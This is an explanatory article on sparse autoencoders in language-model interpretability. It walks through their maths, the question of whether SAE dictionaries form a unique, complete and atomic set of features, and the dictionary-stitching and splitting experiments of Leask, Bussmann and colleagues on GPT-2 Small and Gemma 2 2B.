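# Meta-autoencoders, dictionary stitching and whether sparse dictionaries have canonical units

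## Sparse autoencoders and the hope for one true list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many dictionary entries match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, so SAEs have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. SAEs also encouraged the more ambitious idea that a large enough dictionary would be a complete list of the network's basic features, with the same entries in every training run and none that could be broken down further.

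### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test subject, the list has 768 numbers. Each layer of the model reads the list, computes an update and adds the update back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ in a form that simplifies to

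$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the update from layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information between tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the update from that layer's feedforward block (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream and usually train SAEs on it, though they train some on the activations inside or just after a feedforward block.

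The single neuron, one of the numbers inside a feedforward block, is the obvious unit to study but a poor one, because it can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A researcher who sees such a neuron activate still does not know what the model has recognised. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older example, from the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

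The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. This works because most features are rare. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, seldom appear at the same token, so later layers can usually recover the features that produced a given activation vector. On this account, individual neurons are the wrong units to interpret, and researchers need to find the feature directions instead.

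### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers and computes $m$ strengths, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{c} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

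$E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are learned bias vectors. The dictionary size, $m$, is usually several times $n$ and sometimes hundreds of times $n$. Each of the $m$ entries is a latent. A latent has a rule for when it is active (a row of the encoder matrix, with its bias) and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (a column of the decoder matrix), which is the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ makes every strength nonnegative and most of them exactly zero. Many papers call latents "features", but the two terms are kept separate here because the dispute is over whether an SAE's latents are the model's own features.

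Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Papers report its average over many inputs as the mean squared error (MSE). The second term penalises activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Some versions add a third term to revive dead latents, which have stopped responding to any input. No term rewards latents for making sense to a person, so any interpretability is a by-product of training for accuracy and sparsity.

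A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation vector of three numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (2.0, 1.3, 1.5)$, and a dictionary of four latents with decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{d}_4 = (0, 0, -1)$. Let the encoder use the same four vectors, with every bias at zero. The raw scores are the dot products of $\mathbf{x}$ with each vector: 2.0, 1.3, 1.98 and −1.5. Suppose $\sigma$ keeps the two highest scores and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is then

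$$2.0 \times (1, 0, 0) + 1.98 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0,\ 1.188,\ 1.584)$$

Two latents and their strengths reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ with a squared error of $0.112^2 + 0.084^2 = 0.0196$, about 0.25% of the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$.

L0 is the average number of latents active per input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. In the toy case, L0 is 2 and the dictionary has 4 latents. Real dictionaries use a much smaller fraction of their latents on each input. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested the hope for a single list in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used a GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 latents and an L0 of about 42.

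Researchers mostly compare latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the toy dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ have 0. Cosine similarity takes little compute because it needs no text, but it measures only what a latent adds, not when the latent is active. Leask and colleagues checked whether this matters for two of their GPT-2 dictionaries. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, similarity of direction and similarity of activation were strongly correlated (a coefficient of determination of 0.87).

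SAEs differ in how they enforce sparsity. The original method, L1, sets the penalty $S$ to the sum of the strengths, a smooth substitute for counting the active latents. This penalty makes every strength too small. In the toy case with $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when the first latent's strength is 1.9, although 2.0 would give a better reconstruction. Training could also lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length one.

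TopK drops the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI have the encoder keep the $k$ largest strengths for each input and zero the rest, as in the toy case, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. Every input then gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical phrase. BatchTopK lets that number vary. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) pool the strengths from a batch of inputs and keep the largest, an average of $k$ per input. One of their SAEs used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch, so the latents used for one input do not depend on the other inputs.

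### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set, complete means that it contains every feature needed, and atomic means that none of its units can be divided into smaller ones.

Two equally good training runs that produce different lists would count against uniqueness. A latent from another dictionary would count against completeness if it carried information the list lacks, which should show up as better reconstruction when the latent is added to the list. A latent that breaks down into simpler units, each meaningful by itself, would count against atomicity.

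A latent can be monosemantic without being atomic. It is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept, but that concept may have parts. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is monosemantic, but it would not be atomic if it were a blend of directions for bridges, San Francisco and tourist sights.

These requirements apply to dictionaries, so even if a dictionary fails them, the network may still have canonical units that another method could find. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

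### The 2023 conjecture and two observations that pulled apart

Researchers wanted a complete list of a model's features before there were SAEs that seemed able to supply one. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote of being able to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) quotes this line as what many researchers hope to get from SAEs. Safety was part of the appeal. Showing that a model will never lie, for instance, requires knowing that every feature connected with lying has been found.

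In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model whose feedforward block has 512 neurons. One encouraging result was a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. No single neuron does the same job. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary could be as large as one liked. These "true features" would often sit in tight clusters of near-identical directions, and a dictionary too small to list every member of a cluster would cover the same ground with fewer, vaguer latents. The choice of dictionary size would then not be critical, since a small dictionary would be a fair summary of a large one. They left open whether models are really composed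 of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

The training loss alone cannot support the conjecture. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every point in the space. That dictionary would have the best possible loss but no structure. So if true features exist, an SAE has to find them at some finite size, and researchers need something other than the loss to determine when it has.

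The conjecture came from an observation about base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third made no sense to the researchers until they noticed how strongly it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. It was responding to strings that encode ordinary readable text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more for base64. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones is called feature splitting, and it fits the conjecture well because the small dictionary had already represented base64, though coarsely.

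A second observation fits less well. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. To test coverage, they gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, had the model write explanations of them, and asked a human rater whether any explanation singled out the concept. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text nearly always had a latent. Rare ones were less likely to, but the larger dictionaries covered more of them. The same held for cities, animals and foods. A cluster of latents about earthquakes appeared at 4 million and 34 million but had no counterpart at 1 million.

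Templeton and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens gets its own latent only when the dictionary has about a billion working latents. Their largest SAE was well short of that, since about 65% of its latents were dead. It had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could name all of them when asked. However, the researchers caution that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of latents, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

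In the base64 case, a larger dictionary seems to redescribe what a smaller one already had, while in the elements case it seems to add features the smaller one lacked, unless combinations of other latents already represented them. Individual examples cannot show how much of a large dictionary is redescription and how much is new, and nobody had measured this systematically before 2025.

### One result on uniqueness

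Uniqueness is the easiest of the three properties to test, because one can train the same SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose did this with pairs of SAEs trained on the same data that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Latents come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm that matches latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, about 30% of the features were shared. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, so a single training run leaves out meaningful features that appear in another.

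Overlap falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training, and SAEs trained with L1 agree with each other much more than TopK ones do. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with L1 on GPT-2 Small and found that 94% of latents had a close match (cosine above 0.7) in another SAE of the same size. Their matching was looser because several latents could share one counterpart, but that probably explains little of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose got almost the same fraction with nearest-neighbour matching as with one-to-one matching.

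*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of seed dependence across several models and SAE types, reports that latents which do not recur across runs have little individual effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. It also reports that these latents lie in low-dimensional regions of the activation space that do recur. Two SAEs can therefore find the same region but represent it with different directions. This makes the inconsistency less serious than the 30% figure suggests, but it still means that the SAEs do not produce one shared list of features.

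Completeness and atomicity are harder to test. To test completeness, Leask and colleagues devised stitching, which moves latents between dictionaries of different sizes. To test atomicity, they devised the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE.

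## Completeness: what a small dictionary misses

Leask and colleagues test a small dictionary for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE and checking whether the reconstruction error falls. This is the insertion half of stitching. The other half, swapping groups of latents, deals with information that both dictionaries already have.

### How insertion works

An SAE's reconstruction is a bias vector plus a sum over latents, so latents from two SAEs can go into one sum. Let $S$ be the latents kept from the smaller SAE, with strengths $f_i$ and decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. Let $L$ be the latents taken from the larger SAE, with strengths $g_j$ and decoder directions $\mathbf{e}_j$. The stitched reconstruction is

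$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = w\,\mathbf{c}_S + (1-w)\,\mathbf{c}_L + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in L} g_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{e}_j, \qquad w = \frac{|S|}{|S|+|L|}$$

Each inserted latent keeps its own encoder weights, so it is active on the same inputs as before and with the same strength. This holds because the SAEs in these experiments compute each latent's strength separately. In a TopK SAE, only $k$ latents can be active on each input, so a new latent would displace another.

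The vectors $\mathbf{c}_S$ and $\mathbf{c}_L$ are the decoder biases of the two SAEs. Adding both in full would count the bias twice, so the formula averages them, weighted by how many latents come from each SAE. With one latent added to a dictionary of 768, $w$ is 768/769 and the bias hardly changes. The weighting matters little, because Leask and colleagues found that their SAEs' biases have a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 and differ in length by less than 0.1%, and that swapping them has a negligible effect on the error.

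The name comes from model stitching, in which researchers join layers of one neural network to layers of another. Each network has its own coordinate system, so the researchers generally have to train a transformation between the two. Two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model don't need one, because both take in and reconstruct that model's activation vectors, and a given direction means the same thing in either dictionary.

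A two-dimensional example with activation vector $\mathbf{x} = (4.8, 3.4)$ and all biases zero shows how insertion can help or hurt. The smaller SAE has one latent, with direction $(1, 0)$, and reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ as $(4.8, 0)$, a squared error of $3.4^2 = 11.56$. The larger SAE reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, using direction $(0, 1)$ at strength 2 and direction $(0.96, 0.28)$ at strength 5. Inserting the $(0, 1)$ latent, which is perpendicular to the existing direction, gives $(4.8, 2)$ and cuts the squared error to 1.96. Inserting the $(0.96, 0.28)$ latent instead gives $(9.6, 1.4)$ and raises the squared error to 27.04. That latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with $(1, 0)$, so the stitched SAE adds nearly the same direction twice and overshoots.

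The general condition is simple. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct, and insert a latent with strength $g$ and a direction $\mathbf{e}$ of length one. The squared error becomes

$$\|\mathbf{r} - g\,\mathbf{e}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2g\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{e}) + g^2$$

which is lower than before exactly when $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{e} > g/2$. In words, an inserted latent helps on a given input if the smaller SAE is missing more than half of the latent's strength along its direction.

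### The ten dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, each twice the size of the one before. Each uses the same L1 penalty, reads the residual stream at layer 8 of 12, and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. They also used two ready-made SAEs for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, taken from the public collection Gemma Scope.

| Model | Dictionary size | L0 | MSE | Prediction recovered |
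|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.876 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.915 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.937 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.949 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.958 |
| GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.963 |
| GPT-2 Small | 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.967 |
| GPT-2 Small | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 0.980 |
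| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 0.982 |

The last column measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with the real activations, and 0 means it does no better than with the average activation vector. MSE depends on the scale of a model's activations, so it is comparable only between SAEs for the same model.

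### Inserting 1,536 latents one at a time

The most detailed results come from the two smallest dictionaries. The researchers inserted each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent SAE by itself and recorded the change in MSE, along with the latent's highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Latents with a low similarity nearly always lowered the MSE, while latents with a high similarity mostly raised it. The effect switched at a similarity of about 0.7, so the researchers call latents below that threshold novel latents and latents above it reconstruction latents.

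Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier forum post on the same experiments, give the counts:

| | Lowered MSE | Raised MSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 | 879 |
| All latents | 909 | 627 | 1,536 |

Of the novel latents, 96% improved the smaller SAE, while 68% of the reconstruction latents made it worse. In the summary at the top of the post, Bussmann and Leask say about 35% of the latents are novel. But their table lists 657 of 1,536 as novel, or 43%, which is the figure to use for this pair. Counting the latents that lowered the MSE when inserted alone requires no threshold and gives a higher share, 59%.

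One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the 768-latent SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". Of the next two, both at 0.30, one responds to expressions of certainty such as "surely" and the other to words about protection and privacy. All three are loosely related in meaning, but none is a substitute. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and those two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

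If the smaller SAE lacks "make sure", its error should be unusually high where the phrase occurs. Leask and colleagues compared the MSE of both SAEs on inputs where the larger SAE's latent is active and inputs where it is not:

| | Latent inactive | Latent active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536-latent SAE | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768-latent SAE | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs do worse on these inputs, but the smaller SAE's error rises twice as much. The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents. Alone, this is modest evidence, because text that contains "make sure" might be harder for a small dictionary for some other reason. Insertion is a more direct test because the added latent is the only change.

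Inserting all 657 novel latents together cut the MSE of the 768-latent SAE by almost 10%, to roughly 2.45, which closed about half of the gap to the 1,536-latent SAE. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop version of the work, warns that researchers may be using SAEs that lack features crucial to the task they are studying.

The pattern also appears in other models. In the Gemma pair, adding latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one tended to lower its MSE if they resembled nothing already in it, though the threshold was a cosine similarity of about 0.4. Bussmann and Leask report similar results for two SAEs on the open model Pythia-410M.

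### How much depends on the threshold

Leask and colleagues chose both thresholds by looking at the data. For the 1,536-latent SAE, they measured the 96% success rate on the same insertions they used to choose the threshold, so the rate is not an independent test of it. Bussmann and Leask describe 0.7 as chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" and note that it is close to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, above which two vectors are more aligned than perpendicular.

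The insertion condition gives a stronger reason for a value near 0.7. Suppose that an activation vector has length $s$ and points exactly along the inserted latent's direction, and that the smaller SAE has only one direction to represent it with, at cosine similarity $c$. The smaller SAE's lowest possible squared error is then $s^2(1 - c^2)$. Inserting the latent at strength $s$ reconstructs the whole vector, so the smaller SAE's own contribution becomes the error, with a squared length of $s^2c^2$. The error therefore falls only if $c^2$ is below one half, so the break-even point is $c = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$.

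Real dictionaries can combine several directions, and then the highest single cosine similarity understates the overlap. Suppose a latent is an equal blend of three perpendicular directions, all of which the smaller SAE has. Its cosine similarity to each is only 0.58, so the 0.7 rule would class it as novel, even though the smaller SAE can reconstruct it perfectly. Adding it would make the reconstruction twice as large as it should be. A larger dictionary has more directions to combine, which could be why the Gemma threshold is lower, but differences in the model or SAE training could also explain it. Because the threshold varies, the share of latents that count as novel is not comparable between models.

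The rule also makes the opposite error. Of all the latents that lowered the MSE, 281 (31%) were classed as reconstruction latents. A latent can have a close match in the smaller SAE and still add information, for instance if it is active on inputs where its match is inactive or too weak. The two classes are therefore a rough sorting by direction. The finding that the smaller SAE lacks information follows from the individual changes in MSE and does not depend on the classes.

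### The cost in sparsity

Inserting novel latents improves reconstruction but increases the number of active latents. Adding the 657 novel latents to the 768-latent SAE raises its L0 from 35.2 to 53.1. The resulting 1,425-latent dictionary is slightly smaller than the ordinary 1,536-latent SAE, but its L0 is well above that SAE's 39.5. With its original decoder directions, the stitched dictionary also has a higher MSE, about 2.45 against 2.22.

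This makes the 10% gain harder to interpret. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that training an SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also raise L0 and lower the MSE. A commenter on the post recommended considering the two numbers together, because a run with better MSE and worse L0 is easy to misjudge. The fair comparison would be a 768-latent SAE trained to an L0 of about 53, which neither the post nor the paper includes. If that SAE also reached an MSE of 2.45, the original SAE's shortfall might be due as much to a tight limit on active latents as to missing directions.

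The post's reply to the commenter defends the higher L0 by arguing that low L0 is mainly a proxy for interpretability, and that insertion does not change when a latent is active. This is a reasonable defence of the stitched dictionary as a tool, but it does not settle how much of the improvement comes from new information.

### A control for chance differences

Because SAEs also vary with the random seed, some latents would count as novel even if dictionary size had no effect. A reader of the forum post suggested running the analysis on SAEs of equal size. Leask and colleagues included part of that control in their later paper, where they compared SAEs of 3,072 latents and found a close match for 94% of latents. The remaining 6% would count as novel, versus 43% when a 1,536-latent SAE is compared with a 768-latent one. If the 6% figure carries over to that pair, chance differences explain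 about a seventh of the novelty and dictionary size explains most of the rest.

The allowance for chance would have to be larger for large TopK dictionaries, where Paulo and Belrose found much more disagreement between seeds. The 94% figure is also a match rate between directions, and the paper does not report the effect of inserting the unmatched 6%. If those latents also lower the MSE, each SAE lacks information that another SAE of the same size has captured. The 6% would then be further evidence of incompleteness, with a cause other than size, and calling it "noise" would be misleading.

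### Whether some larger dictionary would be complete

A dictionary of 768 latents is unsurprisingly incomplete, because it has only as many latents as GPT-2 Small's activation vector has dimensions, and superposition is supposed to let the model represent far more features than that. The 2023 conjecture was about arbitrarily large dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that novel latents are to be expected even if the list of true features is finite, because small dictionaries recover the most common features and larger ones add rarer ones.

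The conjecture depends on whether larger dictionaries eventually stop adding novel latents. Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure for each doubling from 768 to 12,288 latents, and adding the novel latents improved reconstruction on average at every stage. Bussmann and Leask also built what they call Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the 768-latent dictionary, went through the next six sizes in order, and added every latent whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything collected so far. The result had about 40,000 latents. The six larger SAEs have 96,768 latents between them, so about 41% were novel, almost the same share as in the first doubling. Half of those 96,768 belong to the largest SAE, so the share is very unlikely to have fallen close to zero at that size.

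However, some of this novelty is only apparent. As the researchers added latents from more sizes, reconstruction started getting worse unless they retrained the decoder. They attribute this to directions that the added latents still share, which made the stitched SAE overshoot, as in the three-way blend. With a retrained decoder, the 40,000-latent dictionary reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304 latents, but it was much less sparse. An intermediate version with 10,485 latents already had an L0 of 110.

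The MSE column of the table covers a wider range of sizes but gives less direct evidence. The first doubling of dictionary size lowers the MSE by 18%, and the last lowers it by between 5% and 6%. L0 rises over the first three doublings, which accounts for some of the early gain. L0 is roughly flat from 6,144 latents upward, yet the MSE falls by another 30%. Larger dictionaries therefore continue to lower the MSE up to 98,304 latents.

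A falling MSE curve does not prove that features are still missing. Gao and colleagues say that comparing MSE across dictionary sizes is "not a fair comparison", because a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck. Picking one latent out of 768 conveys at most 9.6 bits, compared with 16.6 for one out of 98,304. The larger SAE can therefore describe an input more precisely with the same number of active latents, even if it contains no new feature.

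Gao and colleagues also found that their own curves, for TopK SAEs, fit much better with a constant term, which represents error that remains at any dictionary size. For GPT-4 with 32 active latents per input, their formula puts this floor at about 20% of the error from always predicting the average activation. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. The floor is an extrapolation, and it cannot hold for an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every point in the space. For dictionaries that could be trained, it suggests that increasing the size at a fixed sparsity would still leave part of the activation unexplained. This could happen even if the dictionary contained every feature that fits the SAE's assumptions.

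The error can also fall without the dictionary finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider feature manifolds, their term for features that take up more than one dimension, such as a circle of possible values. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, which is a single feature, the loss kept falling slightly as the dictionary grew from a few latents to dozens, each active on a shorter arc.

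To see what this does to a whole dictionary, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. An ideal SAE divides its $m$ latents among the features to make the total loss as small as possible. The result depends on which exponent is larger:

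| | Total loss | Number of features found |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$ | proportional to $m$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | proportional to $m^{-\beta}$ | proportional to $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth downward curve is not enough to tell whether the number of features found is growing in proportion to the dictionary's size. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features. The shortfall can be much larger if one very common feature takes up latents. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

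Michaud and colleagues do not know which case describes real SAEs, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of manifolds in real networks. Their experiments give some reason to doubt the worst case. The value $\beta \approx 0.05$ comes from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, on which a feature always has the same strength. When strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Heavy tiling of low-dimensional manifolds should also leave many latents with nearly identical neighbours, but they found few such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. If tiling is rare, most of the continuing fall in MSE must come from features too infrequent for the smaller dictionaries to include, or from latents that divide and recombine features those dictionaries already represent.

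## Splitting and merging: how latents change with dictionary size

More than half of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE closely resemble latents in the 768-latent SAE, and adding one of them to the smaller SAE usually makes its reconstruction worse. Leask and colleagues therefore swap these latents in for their counterparts. The swaps show how a larger dictionary represents information that a smaller one already captured.

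### How a swap works

The latents of both SAEs are points in a graph. A latent of the smaller SAE is linked to a latent of the larger one if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is above the threshold, which is 0.7 for GPT-2. Latents within the same SAE are never linked, so the graph is bipartite. Latents that connect to each other, directly or through other latents, form a group. A swap replaces all of a group's small-SAE latents with all of its large-SAE latents.

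The following similarities are made up. The columns are latents of a small SAE and the rows are latents of a larger one.

| | Days of the week | Sports fixtures | "with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Weekend days | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Weekend matches | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| "with" | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| "make sure" | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The two "with" latents form their own group. "Make sure" has no link and counts as novel. The other five latents form one group, because "weekend matches" has a link to both "days of the week" and "sports fixtures". Swapping that group removes two latents and adds three. The researchers have to swap the whole group at once, because if they removed only "days of the week" and inserted its three matches, "weekend matches" would overlap with the "sports fixtures" latent still in the dictionary.

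In the notation used for insertion, with $G_S$ and $G_L$ as the group's members from the smaller and larger SAE, the reconstruction after a swap is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \sum_{i \in G_S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in G_L} g_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{e}_j$$

apart from a negligible change in the bias.

### From 768 to 12,288 latents

Leask and colleagues used both operations to move from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one in four doublings. In each doubling they first inserted the novel latents one by one, which raised L0 and lowered the MSE. They then swapped the groups, which lowered L0 on average. Bussmann and Leask made the swaps in order of cosine similarity. For the first doubling, the published figures give the state before and after each step:

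| | Latents | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768-latent SAE | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| After inserting 657 novel latents | 1,425 | 53.1 | about 2.45 |
| 1,536-latent SAE | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

The swaps produce the dictionary in the last row if any small-SAE latents without a match are also removed. Over all four doublings, L0 rises only from 35.2 to 43.9, while the MSE falls by 46%.

The paper's main text says that insertion and swapping both improve reconstruction on average. This seems to conflict with an appendix figure, which shows that swaps generally raise the MSE, though they almost always lower L0. The forum post explains that the figure measures the effect of each swap individually. The main text describes the cumulative path, on which each swap follows many others.

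The table supports the main text's claim for the first doubling. After insertion the MSE is still about 0.23 above that of the 1,536-latent SAE, so the swaps together must remove roughly that much. Two things could reconcile this with the appendix. A few swaps might lower the MSE a lot while most raise it a little, and the appendix figure leaves out outliers. The effects of swaps also do not simply add up. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the current error, and suppose two swaps change the reconstruction by $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. The squared error after both is

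$$\|\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \left(\|\mathbf{u}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{u}\right) + \left(\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right) + 2\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

Each bracket is the effect of one swap alone, and the last term is their interaction. With $\mathbf{r} = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{u} = (0.5, 1)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, -1)$, either swap alone raises the squared error from 1 to 1.25, but both together reduce it to zero. Such interactions are likely because the larger SAE's latents were trained together, not with the smaller SAE's latents. Neither the paper nor the post distinguishes between the two explanations.

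The abstract of *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* describes interpolation "with monotonically decreasing reconstruction error". The error decreases across the sequence of trained SAEs, but it may not decrease with every swap.

The first doubling also fits less clearly with the distinction that Bussmann and Leask propose, in which novel latents mostly reduce the MSE and reconstruction latents mostly reduce L0. Almost half of the fall in MSE comes from the swaps. Some of that may be a delayed benefit of insertion, since a novel latent can overlap with small-SAE latents until a swap removes them. Even so, the larger SAE's reconstruction latents seem to reduce the MSE as well as L0.

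The same procedure gives a smooth path between the two Gemma SAEs. Stopping anywhere along such a path gives a usable dictionary with its own balance of size, L0 and MSE. This counts against the idea that one dictionary size is the natural one.

### Frankenstein's SAE

Frankenstein's SAE, the stitched dictionary of about 40,000 latents, results from repeating the insertions and leaving out the swaps. It had a lower MSE than the ordinary SAE with 98,304 latents, but making it did not take less compute, because its seven source SAEs have 97,536 latents in total.

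The comparison is unfair because each insertion raises L0, the average number of latents active per input, and without swaps nothing lowers it again. The version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, against 44.1 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. It therefore used about two and a half times as many latents per input, which improves reconstruction in any SAE. A fair test would again use an ordinary SAE trained to the same L0, which Bussmann and Leask did not do.

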